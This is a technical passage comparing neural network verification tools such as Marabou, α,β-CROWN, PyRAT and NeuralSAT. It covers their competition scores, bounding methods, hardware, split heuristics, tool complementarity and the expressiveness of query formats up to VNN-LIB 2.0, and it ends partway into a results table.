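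A tool's rank also depends as much on how many benchmarks it supports as on how well it performs on them, because, as Brix and colleagues point out, the benchmark scores are added up. In 2024 nnenum solved 1,398 queries, four more than Marabou, but scored 572.5, nearly 180 points less. It had entered nine benchmarks and Marabou all twelve. Averaged over the benchmarks each tool entered, nnenum scored 63.6 and Marabou 62.6. Marabou finished ahead because it could read more kinds of network, which helps a user with varied problems but doesn't matter to one who only needs to verify small ReLU controllers.

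Places don't measure a tool's progress either. Marabou fell from second place in 2024, although its code was the same as the year before. Six of the twelve regular benchmarks in 2024 had not counted the year before. Marabou earned 76% of the available score on the six that returned and 50% on the six new ones. The change of benchmarks clearly hurt Marabou, but it doesn't fully explain the fall, because PyRAT scored higher on both groups, with 87% and 80%.

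The competition also tests a limited range of properties. Until 2026 every property had to fit VNN-LIB 1.0, so tools earned no points for supporting a richer query language, and some proposers had to build parts of the property into the network itself. For example, the linearizenn benchmark compares a controller's output with a linear function of its inputs. The format couldn't express this, so the proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output.

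Time limits of a minute or two suit software that checks many properties in a row. An engineer who wants to certify a single aircraft controller could let the verifier run for a week, and the ranking doesn't show which tool would settle more queries in that time. Many of the 2017 proofs about ACAS Xu took hours and were still useful.

Finally, the competition compares complete packages. Teams may tune their tools for each benchmark and, in effect, for each network, and some tune much more than others. In 2024 the Marabou and α,β-CROWN entries also differed in hardware, bounding method and search, and a final score can't separate the effects of these differences.

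## Whether hardware, the linear solver or the search explains the gap

Marabou and α,β-CROWN run on different hardware, bound each case differently and search differently. Comparisons that hold some of these factors fixed suggest that the bounding method matters most. Tools with bounds that take less computation beat Marabou even on the same kind of CPU machine. A GPU helps a lot on large networks but can slow a verifier down on small ones. The search matters too, but a verifier that searches like an SMT solver can come close to α,β-CROWN if it uses the same fast bounds.

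### Same CPUs, different bounds

In 2024 PyRAT and Marabou ran on the same type of machine, with 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU. PyRAT scored 1000.8 to Marabou's 751.0, and Brix and colleagues report that it solved 1,760 queries to Marabou's 1,394. The lack of a GPU therefore can't explain why Marabou finished behind PyRAT.

PyRAT relies mainly on zonotopes, which are sets of possible neuron values that record how the values depend on one another. It passes a zonotope through the network layer by layer. If the result is too loose, it splits the input region on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks. This method is much closer to bound propagation than to Marabou's linear engine, but the two tools differ in many other ways.

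SuperSimple, the minimal verifier that never splits a case, is a more extreme test. It ran on the same CPU machine type in 2026 and solved 1,551 of the 3,373 queries, or 46%. According to Ladner and colleagues, Kaulen entered it partly to show how far a non-expert could get with simple techniques and modest hardware. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. It also solved more queries than nnenum, a complete verifier on the same machine type, but nnenum proved more properties (683 to 544) on fewer benchmarks. Many competition queries therefore need neither a GPU nor a search, though SuperSimple's result doesn't show that a tool can do without a search when the proofs are hard.

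The widest comparison on equal hardware is in König's (2025) Leiden University thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, in the part titled *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. König tested eight complete verifiers on robustness queries for 79 image classifiers, 41 for handwritten digits and 38 for CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 images per network. The main tests used ε = 0.012, and König repeated them with eight other values between 0.004 and 0.04. All the tools ran with their default settings and had one hour per query. The five CPU tools each had a single core and 3 GB of memory, and the three GPU tools each had a graphics card with 11 GB. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

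The table shows the CPU tools' results on 2,500 queries about ReLU digit classifiers. The mean time excludes queries that no CPU tool solved and counts every other failure as 3,600 seconds.

| Tool | Main bounding method | Properties proved | Mean time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | star sets and linear programs | 1,686 | 389 s |
| VeriNet | symbolic intervals | 1,675 | 263 s |
| Marabou | simplex | 995 | 1,801 s |
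| Neurify | symbolic intervals | 748 | 1,964 s |
| BaBSB | linear programs | 161 | 3,241 s |

VeriNet used symbolic intervals, a form of bound propagation, to prove 68% more properties than Marabou on the same single core. Neurify's low count is weak evidence about its method, because Neurify couldn't read the input format of many of the networks. Nnenum is the exception to the pattern because it solves linear programs. It describes the values of each layer with linear constraints (a star set), but it also has several levels of approximation that need less computation. Linear programming therefore doesn't necessarily make a verifier slow, but it seems to when the verifier has to solve a linear program for most of its cases.

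The 3 GB memory limit and single core also hurt Marabou. The memory limit caused 593 of its 1,499 failures on these queries, according to König's error counts, and its split-and-conquer mode loses most of its benefit on one core. König describes the original Marabou, so the study probably used a version older than Marabou 2.0, which needs far less memory.

### What a cheap bound is worth

In 2021, Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on a single CPU core as well as on a GPU, so we can roughly separate the effects of bounding and hardware. The first row of the table compares the single-core run with BaBSR, which solves a linear program for each case, and the second compares it with the GPU run. Both rows use the mean times per property on the three CIFAR-10 networks.

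| Change | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| From BaBSR to β-CROWN on one core | 9.5 times faster | 16 times | 59 times |
| From one core to a GPU | 2.1 times faster | 2.3 times | 8.2 times |

On all three networks, changing the method contributed more than changing the hardware. The first row is only approximate, since BaBSR's times came from another machine and the two verifiers choose splits differently. The second row is a fairer comparison because the algorithm stays the same.

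The time spent on each branch explains most of the gap in the first row. BaBSR spent about 2.3 seconds per branch on Base. If β-CROWN explored about as many branches on one core as it did on the GPU, it spent 1.2 milliseconds on each. Computing a bound by propagation would then have been nearly 2,000 times faster than solving a linear program, even without a GPU.

Simplex slows verification much less on very small networks. Swisa and Katz ran Marabou on the 300-ReLU ACAS Xu networks and recorded the time and the number of passes through the solver's main loop, which works out to about one millisecond per pass on a single CPU. A pass is only part of a case, so this figure isn't directly comparable with β-CROWN's, but it helps to explain why Marabou keeps up on ACAS Xu. As a network grows, the linear program gains variables and constraints for each unstable neuron. Each simplex step then takes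 longer, and the solver usually needs more steps.

### The same algorithm on a CPU and a GPU

Bound propagation also gets slower as networks grow, and a GPU then becomes useful. The best measurements come from *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026), which compares Luna with auto_LiRPA, running both on CPUs and on a GPU. Luna is a C++ implementation of α-CROWN, the version of CROWN that tunes the slopes of the lower lines. The Python library auto_LiRPA supplies the bounds for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

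Luna begins with interval arithmetic, which identifies many of the stable neurons. It then runs CROWN backwards from the layers whose bounds could still improve, and finally from the output. After that, it tunes the slopes for 20 rounds to raise the lower bounds and another 20 to reduce the upper bounds, repeating the whole CROWN analysis in every round.

The CPU runs used 40 cores, and the GPU runs added an Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory. The table gives the mean time per query in seconds.

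| Benchmark | Parameters | Luna, CPU | Luna, GPU | auto_LiRPA, CPU | auto_LiRPA, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safenlp | 4,000 | 0.47 | 2.27 | 5.10 | 8.38 |
| acasxu | 13,000 | 1.41 | 3.94 | 6.19 | 13.06 |
| collins_rul_cnn | 60,000–262,000 | 3.57 | 2.45 | 5.78 | 9.33 |
| linearizenn | 203,000 | 2.96 | 4.95 | 6.59 | 11.92 |
| cora | 575,000–1.1 million | 8.37 | 5.25 | 9.53 | 11.93 |
| metaroom | 466,000–7.4 million | 1.68 | 3.11 | 5.30 | 9.07 |
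| cifar100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 44.88 | 13.32 | 136.59 | 25.37 |

The GPU made Luna slower on four of these seven benchmarks and auto_LiRPA slower on six. On the smallest networks, most of the time probably goes on starting the program and preparing the GPU, since the calculation itself is tiny. On ACAS Xu, Luna on CPUs was nine times faster than auto_LiRPA on a GPU. (The competition corrects for start-up time, so this difference doesn't affect the rankings.)

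On cifar100, the GPU cut Luna's mean time by a factor of 3.4. The real gain is larger, because the CPU mean covers only the 100 queries that both programs finished. That excludes every query about the larger of the two networks, on which auto_LiRPA always reached the 300-second limit on the CPU. With the GPU, both programs finished all 200 queries.

Running time depends on more than the number of parameters. Some metaroom networks are larger than any in cifar100, yet on the GPU Luna averaged 3.1 seconds per metaroom query and 13.3 per cifar100 query. The metaroom queries allow only tiny camera movements, so few neurons are likely to be unstable, and Luna skips much of the work for stable ones.

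This experiment understates how fast a GPU can be in a full search, because LeCates and Wu computed bounds for one query at a time, whereas a branch-and-bound verifier sends the GPU cases in batches. A GPU that is slower than a CPU on a single ACAS Xu query can still be faster when the query is split into ten thousand subproblems that are processed in batches.

However, a GPU alone doesn't make a verifier good. ACT, a branch-and-bound framework from the University of New South Wales, ran on a GPU machine in 2026 and solved 1,558 queries, only seven more than SuperSimple solved on CPUs. ACT entered fewer benchmarks, but it also finished one place below SuperSimple.

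Luna may be most useful to Marabou. Wu belonged to the Marabou team, and LeCates and Wu designed Luna's C++ interface so that verifiers such as Marabou can call it without starting Python. Marabou already runs plain CROWN at each search state, so Luna would add tuned slopes and the option to use a GPU. On CPUs, Luna's bounds were tighter than auto_LiRPA's on five of eleven benchmarks, equal on four and very slightly looser on two. On linearizenn, its output ranges were about 10% narrower. Tuning can loosen the bounds on hidden neurons while improving those on the output, so Luna keeps the best hidden bounds found so far. These tests measured bounds rather than completed proofs, so they don't show how many more queries Marabou would solve with Luna.

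### An SMT search with fast bounds

The cleanest test of the linear solver would be to replace simplex with GPU bound propagation inside Marabou and change nothing else. NeuralSAT comes closest to that design. In *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) combined the search of a modern SMT solver with a check that relies on approximating the network. They singled out clause learning and restarts as two features of SMT solvers that earlier neural network verifiers lacked.

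NeuralSAT gives each unstable ReLU a Boolean variable, which is true if the neuron is active. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes how the search then repeats a few steps:

1. It chooses a value for one variable.
2. It works out which other values follow logically from the clauses it has learned.
3. It checks whether a counterexample is still possible with these values, using linear bounds on the network and an LP solver.
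4. If no counterexample is possible, it finds out which choices caused the conflict, learns a clause that forbids them, and backtracks.

In the two-neuron example, let p mean that the first neuron is active and q that the second is. The query is whether y ≥ 2.5 is possible. NeuralSAT might set p to true, which leaves an upper bound of 3, and then q to true, which lowers the bound to 2. This is below 2.5, so NeuralSAT has found a conflict and learns the clause "not p or not q". With p still true, the clause forces q to be false. The bound is again 2, and the two conflicts together imply "not p". Once p is false, the bound is 2 whatever q is, so the answer is unsat. The search has visited the same three cases as α,β-CROWN. But in a large network, a learned clause can rule out the same combination of neuron states in many other parts of the search.

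NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN both take their bounds from auto_LiRPA and run on a GPU, so comparing them mainly tests the search. NeuralSAT came second in the corrected 2024 ranking, well ahead of Marabou, which also uses an SMT-style search but has different bounds and hardware. NeuralSAT came second again in 2025. A verifier with an SMT-style search can therefore do much better than Marabou.

NeuralSAT's results were weaker in 2026, when it came fourth, with 83% as many proofs as α,β-CROWN and 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect. This may reflect bugs and output formats more than NeuralSAT's design.

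Clause learning alone doesn't explain NeuralSAT's lead over Marabou. PICID, which adds clause learning to Marabou but leaves out symbolic bound propagation, solved only ten more ACAS Xu queries than Marabou and still finished well behind NeuralSAT. This again suggests that the bounds are the main difference.

The parallel search also seems to matter. In 2023 NeuralSAT finished behind Marabou, although it already used the DPLL(T) design. For 2024 its developers added parallel beam search, which works on several promising cases at once, along with new restart strategies and better use of neuron stability. Once earlier choices make a neuron stable, the search doesn't need to decide its phase. Brix and colleagues quote the team as saying that these changes "improved its performance significantly". The competition scores don't isolate the effect of each change.

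### How much better splits can help

Other experiments keep the solver, the bounds and the machine fixed and change only the rule for choosing splits, which can make a large difference. Swisa and Katz gave Marabou 2,970 robustness queries about one ACAS Xu network, with one CPU and one hour per query. Pseudo-impact timed out on 563 queries, and BaBSR, the splitting rule of the verifier of the same name, timed out on 176. Polarity, which prefers neurons whose input range is most evenly balanced around zero, left 144 unsolved, and the rule that Swisa and Katz trained by reinforcement learning left 122.

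Their program sees the bounds of each neuron, the scores from the older rules and its position in the search. It first imitates the older rules and then learns from its own attempts. After each split, it receives a penalty equal to

(splits that the search made below this point) / (2ᵏ − 1),

where k is the number of undecided neurons. With ten undecided neurons, a complete search would need 1,023 splits. If the verifier finishes after 31, the penalty is only 0.03. The program therefore learns to prefer splits that let the verifier close a branch early.

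Replacing pseudo-impact with polarity removed about three-quarters of the timeouts, and learning removed only a few more. The best branching heuristic also depends on the network. In Davis and colleagues' experiments, pseudo-impact solved 405 of 500 queries on a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, while BaBSR solved 370. On a classifier whose label suggests 20 layers of 20 neurons, pseudo-impact solved 130 and BaBSR solved 183.

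Lookahead, the method that Davis and colleagues tested in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, tries out splits before committing to one. In Marabou it picks ten candidate neurons by polarity. For each candidate it simulates both phases, splits once more below each, and counts how many other neurons become stable. If a split fixes a neurons on one side and b on the other, its score is

ab / (a + b + 1).

A split that fixes nine neurons in one branch and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that fixes five in each scores about 2.3. The formula favours balanced splits because a branch that fixes almost nothing is nearly as hard as the original problem. The simulations can also show that a neuron is active in both branches of a split. That neuron is then active in the whole region, so Marabou doesn't need to split on it.

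Lookahead takes time, so Marabou uses it only for the top five levels of the search. On one easy query it raised the running time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds. On one hard query about a database index, it cut the time from 538 to 66 seconds, including seven seconds of lookahead. On the queries about neuron activation patterns, versions with different lookahead settings solved between 36 and 47, and more lookahead did not consistently help.

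α,β-CROWN gained speed from lookahead but hardly any new solutions. The number of solved queries rose by one on each of two benchmarks and stayed the same on the other four. Its existing rule already simulates one split for each promising neuron, so it had less to gain.

Marabou's choice of splits is thus a weakness on some problems, and its developers can fix it without a GPU or a new linear solver. But lookahead made almost no difference on the larger digit classifiers, so better splits seem unlikely to close the gap on the much larger image networks, where Marabou proved nothing in 2024.

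### Whether the leading tools complement one another

König argued that a tool with a lower total may still solve queries that the leader can't, so it is misleading to treat one tool as simply better than the other, as all these explanations do. One measure of this is a tool's *marginal contribution*, the number of queries that only it solves. Another is its *Shapley value*, the average number of queries it adds when tools join a group one at a time, taken over every possible order.

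Suppose tool A solves ten queries and tool B solves eight, with seven in common, so together they solve 11. A's marginal contribution is 3 and B's is 1. A adds ten queries if it joins first and three if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6.5. B's is 4.5. Shapley values always add up to the total the group solves.

König computed both measures separately for the CPU and GPU groups. The table covers ReLU networks with ε = 0.012, and each dataset has 2,500 queries. "Unique" is the marginal contribution within the group.

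| Tool | Digits: solved | Unique | Shapley | CIFAR-10: solved | Unique | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CPU** | | | | | | |
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| **GPU** | | | | | | |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
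| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |

On the digit networks, every CPU tool solved some queries that the other four didn't. α,β-CROWN solved the most queries overall, but none that both other GPU tools missed. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB solved about 500 more queries than α,β-CROWN. König concluded that the leading tools strongly complement one another and that no single one represents the state of the art.

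The numbers support a weaker version of this claim, since most of the unique contributions are small. König also ran two CPU tools side by side, each with half the time. VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 of the digit queries, only 18 more than VeriNet alone. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

Some of the larger differences come from software compatibility. All five CPU tools returned errors on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 queries, and BaDNB failed on many digit networks for technical reasons. The CIFAR-10 results also provide little evidence about the tools' ability to prove properties, since 2,262 of the 2,364 queries that any GPU tool solved had counterexamples. So at least 148 of BaDNB's 250 unique answers were counterexamples. These differences matter to someone who uses the tools unmodified, but they don't show that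 one algorithm can prove properties that another can't.

Marabou looks better when the region is larger. Over all nine values of ε, it solved 784 digit queries that no other CPU tool solved, nearly twice as many as VeriNet, the next best. König then compared the CPU and GPU tools at equal cost. A suitable GPU machine cost about 47 times as much per hour to rent, so each GPU tool received only 77 seconds per query instead of an hour. König stresses that this comparison is only illustrative. α,β-CROWN still solved about twice as many digit queries as Marabou (18,907 to 9,457), but Marabou accounted for 44% of the unique contributions and α,β-CROWN for 3%. On CIFAR-10, Marabou made no unique contributions.

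Marabou's unique contributions are the best evidence that it can do something the GPU tools can't. But König had no independent record of the right answers and treated a result without a counterexample as unsat, so a wrong unsat answer would look like a unique success. On the digit problems, 98% of Marabou's answers were unsat, compared with 92% of α,β-CROWN's. Marabou's share of the unique contributions rises to 61% if only unsat answers count. These figures don't show that Marabou's answers were wrong, but nobody can rely on the answers until another tool confirms them.

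The Shapley values in the joint comparison don't fit the definition of a Shapley value. Nnenum solved 15,144 digit queries. With eight tools, it joins first in one-eighth of the orders and gets credit for all of those queries, so its share must be at least 8%, but the table gives 3%. The marginal contributions are therefore safer to use.

König also reanalysed the 2022 competition, where α,β-CROWN dominated the GPU group and neither of the other two GPU tools made a unique contribution. On the convolutional image networks, Marabou solved 36 queries that no other tool solved, compared with 15 for α,β-CROWN, although α,β-CROWN solved 312 in total and Marabou 122. König suggests that the competition showed less variety among GPU tools because it tested robustness on only 17 networks instead of 79. Tuning is another likely reason, since competition teams adapt their tools to the benchmarks in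 advance.

In later competitions, other tools could have added less to α,β-CROWN's results. In 2024 it had the best score on all 12 regular benchmarks and left 102 of 2,387 queries unsolved, so all its rivals together could have added at most about 4%. In 2026 it left 209 of 3,373 unsolved. It still had a broad lead that year, but its score was 56 points short of the maximum, so at least one other tool beat it on at least one benchmark.

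The case for using several tools is stronger when they run with default settings. In tests by Xu and colleagues on small digit classifiers, for example, MIPVerify usually did better than an untuned β-CROWN. Marabou did worse than MIPVerify, so the CPU tool worth adding for these classifiers was a MILP solver. König's finding therefore still seems to hold for small networks and untuned tools, but the later competitions give it little support among tools that experts have tuned.

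## Which questions each tool can express

Most competition queries specify a box of inputs and a short list of outputs that would violate the property being checked. Marabou accepts many other kinds of query, including ones with conditions on hidden neurons, several linked copies of a network, or long combinations of "and" and "or". This used to be one of its clearest advantages, but the advantage is smaller now because users can rewrite most of these queries for a GPU tool or a MILP solver, and the competition's file format began to support many of them directly in 2026.

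### What "or" costs

Suppose the inputs come from ten sensors, and each sensor can read in any of three separate ranges. The query then contains ten clauses that must all hold, each with three alternatives. A verifier that accepts only plain lists of conditions needs one query for every way of choosing an alternative from each clause, which makes

3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries.

At one second each, they would take more than 16 hours.

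An SMT solver doesn't have to expand the clauses in advance. It picks an alternative for one clause, checks whether a counterexample is still possible, and looks at the next clause only if it is. Take the two-neuron network again, with both inputs in [−1, 1], and suppose the query asks for an input with y ≥ 1 that also satisfies ten clauses. The first clause is

x₁ ≤ −0.5, or x₁ ≥ 0.9, or x₂ ≥ 0.9.

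If the solver tries x₁ ≤ −0.5, neither z₁ nor z₂ can exceed 0.5, and the triangle relaxation gives

y ≤ 0.4x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 0.6.

This rules out y ≥ 1 whatever the other nine clauses require, so one calculation replaces 3⁹ = 19,683 of the separate queries.

Other clauses may help less, and in the worst case the solver has to try every combination. But ten clauses have 59,049 combinations, fewer than the 65,536 (2¹⁶) for 16 unstable ReLUs, and verifiers often handle networks with hundreds of unstable ReLUs. Expanding the clauses first is slow because each of the 59,049 resulting queries starts its own search over the ReLUs and repeats much of the same work.

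Ordinary robustness has only one clause, so it avoids the rapid growth in the number of queries, which happens only when several clauses must hold together. Ladner and colleagues describe the competition's specifications as lists of alternatives, each a list of conditions, so anyone writing a benchmark with ten clauses would have to multiply them out into that form.

Even the expanded form may be manageable for a small network, because a GPU can bound thousands of cases in one batch. In the clipping experiments, plain α,β-CROWN processed 142 million subproblems about small neural controllers in 115 seconds. Ten clauses would be easy at that rate, but 20 clauses would produce 3.5 billion cases. Large networks would become difficult with far fewer clauses, since each case takes longer and fewer fit in a batch.

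### Writing a query in Marabou

A Marabou query can be a few lines of Python. The code below asks a question about the two-neuron network: if x₁ is at least 0.6, can y be three times x₁ or more? (Python counts from zero, so `x[0]` is x₁.)

```
q = Marabou.read_onnx("two_neurons.onnx")
x, y = q.inputVars[0], q.outputVars[0]
q.addConstraint(Var(x[0]) >= 0.6)
q.addConstraint(Var(x[0]) <= 1)
q.addConstraint(Var(x[1]) >= -1)
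q.addConstraint(Var(x[1]) <= 1)
q.addConstraint(Var(y[0]) >= 3 * Var(x[0]))
q.solve()
```

The answer is unsat because y is at most x₁ + 1, which is less than 3x₁ whenever x₁ is above 0.5. The last constraint compares an output with an input, which VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express.

Conditions on hidden neurons work the same way. To require that a ReLU be active, the user sets the lower bound of its input variable to 0. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu et al.) describes how researchers used this to verify rules about activation patterns, which state that the network makes a particular prediction whenever certain neurons are active and others are inactive.

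The user enters a disjunction as a list of alternatives, each of which can contain several linear conditions. Marabou can split on the disjunction, pass it to Gurobi, or include it in a proof certificate.

Users can write a query's constraints by hand instead of loading them from a network file. Researchers did this for the rounding steps in quantized networks, which use whole numbers to save memory, because PyTorch could not save these networks in ONNX, the standard file format for networks. The unknowns can also be a network's weights instead of its inputs. Marabou has helped to find the smallest change to a network's weights that corrects a given mistake.

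### A job scheduler, robot loops and explanations

The most ambitious of these applications concerns Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a cluster of computers. Each job consists of stages, some of which must wait for others to finish. Decima scores every stage that is ready to run, and the cluster runs the one with the highest score. *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Decima is strategy-proof, meaning that users can't get a job scheduled earlier by misreporting the resources it needs.

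Decima is a graph neural network in which each stage repeatedly combines information from connected stages. Written as ordinary layers, it is more than 100 layers deep, while most verifiers at the time targeted networks with fewer than 20. Graph networks were also hard to represent in ONNX, so the team used Marabou's Python interface to enter Decima and the property as constraints, from which Marabou derived the layers.

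The property contains a large disjunction. To show that stage 1 always outscores stages 4, 5 and 6, the verifier has to rule out

p₁ ≤ p₄, or p₁ ≤ p₅, or p₁ ≤ p₆,

where p is a stage's score. Checking each alternative separately becomes expensive when there are many stages, so Wu and colleagues merged them. Decima computes every score by applying the same small network to a numerical summary of the stage. In their simplified example, the summaries of the three stages lie in [−2, 2], [−1, 3] and [3, 5], so all of them lie in [−2, 5]. If stage 1 outscores every possible stage with a summary in that range, one proof covers all three alternatives. If the merged range is too loose, the verifier takes out stage 6, which shrinks the range to [−2, 3], and checks two cases instead of three.

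They also made the verifier reason backwards from the bad outcome. In another small example, the inputs allow one neuron to take values between −0.1 and 1, but the bad outcome requires a value of −1.5 or less. The two ranges don't overlap, so the property holds and the verifier doesn't need to split any cases.

Some properties concern a sequence of decisions, such as whether one stage can ever run before another. Adding a full copy of Decima for each decision would soon make the query too large. But when a stage finishes, only the part of the network that processes that stage's job changes, so the team reused the rest.

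Verification showed that Decima was strategy-proof in many cases but not all. According to the 2024 description of Marabou, the property held for the vast majority of the job profiles examined. These results apply to particular sets of jobs, with no new jobs arriving, so they don't show how often users could cheat in practice.

Marabou allowed Wu and colleagues to encode Decima, an unusual network. Decima is weaker evidence that searching disjunctions and ReLUs together helps, because they handled the disjunction by merging its alternatives, which developers of other verifiers could also do.

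Copies of a network are also useful for studying controllers that act repeatedly. To find out whether a robot could get stuck in a loop, researchers encoded k copies of its controller, used the state after each action as the input to the next copy, and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops in controllers for which gradient-based search had found none, and researchers later saw such loops on a real robot.

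Formal explanations need much simpler queries. An explanation is a set of input features whose values alone guarantee the network's answer. Suppose the two-neuron network raises an alarm when y ≥ 1, as it does for the input (1, 0.5). If the user fixes x₁ at 1 and lets x₂ vary, y is always 2, so x₁ alone explains the alarm. If the user instead fixes x₂ at 0.5 and lets x₁ vary, y can fall to 0, so x₂ alone does not explain it. Each check is an ordinary query about a box of inputs, which any verifier that handles the network can answer. The main requirement is speed, because finding an explanation takes many similar queries.

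### Asking the same questions without an SMT solver

A MILP solver can handle disjunctions by adding more 0-or-1 variables. For the first clause above, the developer adds three variables with δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ ≥ 1 and writes the first alternative as

x₁ ≤ −0.5 + 1.5(1 − δ₁).

If δ₁ is 1, this requires x₁ ≤ −0.5. If δ₁ is 0, it requires only x₁ ≤ 1, which is true anyway. Ten clauses need 30 such variables, and the solver branches on them only when necessary.

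GPU tools can do something similar if the user adds the clauses to the network as extra layers. Each alternative becomes a quantity that is at least zero when the alternative holds, here −0.5 − x₁, x₁ − 0.9 and x₂ − 0.9. The clause holds if the largest of the three is at least zero, and a ReLU can compute the larger of two numbers:

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

Each clause therefore takes two ReLUs, and ten clauses take 20. The verifier then requires ten outputs to be at least zero and splits on the extra ReLUs when needed. It never has to list the 59,049 combinations. But it also has to relax the extra ReLUs, so its first bounds may be looser.

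Agate, a new entrant in 2026, does this rewriting automatically by combining the network and the whole specification into a single model. It scored zero in the competition because of a bug in how it wrote counterexamples, so the result doesn't show how well the idea works.

The SAT ReLU benchmark is better evidence. Its networks encode logical formulas with 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses, each with three alternatives. Every clause becomes a ReLU, and two more ReLUs per variable force it to be 0 or 1. Expanding 500 such clauses into separate queries would produce more than 10^238 queries. Yet α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, another GPU tool, each solved all 100 problems with a limit of about 100 seconds per problem. Of the four, only NeuralSAT is presented as an SMT-style solver. These networks have a single hidden layer, though, so the results don't show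 how the tools would perform with hundreds of clauses attached to a deep image network.

Other benchmarks also include parts of the specification in the network because VNN-LIB 1.0 couldn't express them. The linearizenn benchmark, described earlier, is a simple case, and ml4acopf is a more complex one. Its networks predict how to run an electrical grid, and the property is that the prediction doesn't violate the grid's physical limits by more than a set tolerance. Calculating the violation requires squares, sines and cosines, so the whole calculation is built into the network. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 ml4acopf queries, vibecheck 66, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40.

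Marabou would have difficulty with that benchmark because sine and cosine aren't among the functions that Wu and colleagues list. Its complete search covers only piecewise-linear functions, although it can refine its approximations of the sigmoid and tanh. The GPU tools accept more kinds of network, though Marabou can combine conditions more freely. The library behind α,β-CROWN handles trigonometric functions, recurrent networks and transformers. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 robustness properties of small vision transformers and 66 of 72 properties of an object detector.

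Rewriting a query also has drawbacks. nn4sys started with a database index made of several small networks, in which the first network chooses which one to use next. Most verifiers couldn't handle that choice, so nn4sys replaced the index with one larger network trained to do the same job. A proof about the larger network doesn't apply to the original system. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) objects to merging networks for the same reason, since the merged file is not the one that runs in the product. It adds that merging prevents a solver from sharing bounds between copies of the same network.

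### A more expressive file format

Some of the pressure to replace VNN-LIB 1.0 came from the developers of the verifiers. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, include members of the Marabou and PyRAT teams. They list four faults in the old format:

- It could describe only one network at a time and could not refer to hidden neurons.
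- It was long-winded. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics filled a couple of thousand lines for a network with 792 inputs.
- It had no formal definition, so nobody could prove that a tool interpreted it correctly.
- It could not refer to a dataset, although many properties concern every image in one.

VNN-LIB 2.0 fixes the first and third of these. A query can declare several networks, each with any number of inputs and outputs, and can name hidden values. Conditions can relate any of these to one another and can multiply variables as well as add and subtract them. They still can't use sine or cosine, so the calculation in ml4acopf would have to stay inside the network. Roy and colleagues also defined the meaning of every query mathematically and checked the definition for consistency in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs.

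The query below is for checking whether increasing x₁ while x₂ stays the same can ever lower the two-neuron network's output y, which would violate monotonicity. It omits the version line and the input bounds.

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  u real [2])
  (declare-output v real [1]))
(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  s real [2])
  (declare-output t real [1]))
(assert (<= u[0] s[0]))
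(assert (== u[1] s[1]))
(assert (> v[0] t[0]))
```

The line `equal-to` marks both declarations as the same network. Bounding each copy separately gives both outputs a range of 0 to 2, which doesn't rule out that the first is larger. Comparing the copies neuron by neuron shows that both ReLUs in the second copy receive inputs at least as large as those in the first, so the second output can't be smaller and the rule holds. The keyword `isomorphic-to` marks two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect solvers to become much faster by sharing bounds between networks in this way.

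The format still covers only individual queries. The user has to turn "for every input" into a search for a counterexample, and write a separate query for each image in a dataset. CAISAR and Vehicle, the two higher-level languages that Cordeiro and colleagues discuss, let the user state a property once and apply it to a whole dataset. CAISAR translates the property into VNN-LIB, so it can use many verifiers. Vehicle can also check that the dimensions in a specification match, and export a proved property to Agda for use in a proof about a larger system. It connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR does. Its default is Marabou, which the developers chose for its flexible input language.

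Marabou benefits from Vehicle, but specification languages like Vehicle could also make Marabou's own interface less important. If a compiler writes the queries, users don't need the verifier's input language to be convenient. They only need a common format that can express the queries, and VNN-LIB 2.0 can express many more of them than its predecessor.

### How the tools did on the new queries

Every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition came in both versions of the VNN-LIB format. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track existed only in VNN-LIB 2.0, with 50 queries each and about 100 seconds per query. The organisers hadn't yet received descriptions of these four when they wrote their report, so the names are the only guide to their content. Presumably, isomorphic ACAS Xu compares pairs of collision-avoidance networks with the same structure, and monotonic ACAS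 Xu compares two runs of one network. The other two concern cruise control with nonlinear conditions and a network with several kinds of input.

Six tools scored points in the extended track. The less familiar ones are NNV and its Python successor n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich. In the table, "46 + 4" means 46 properties proved and 4 counterexamples found, and a dash means the tool has no listed result. The last row gives the score over all six benchmarks, out of a maximum of 600.

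| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT | NNV | n2v | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
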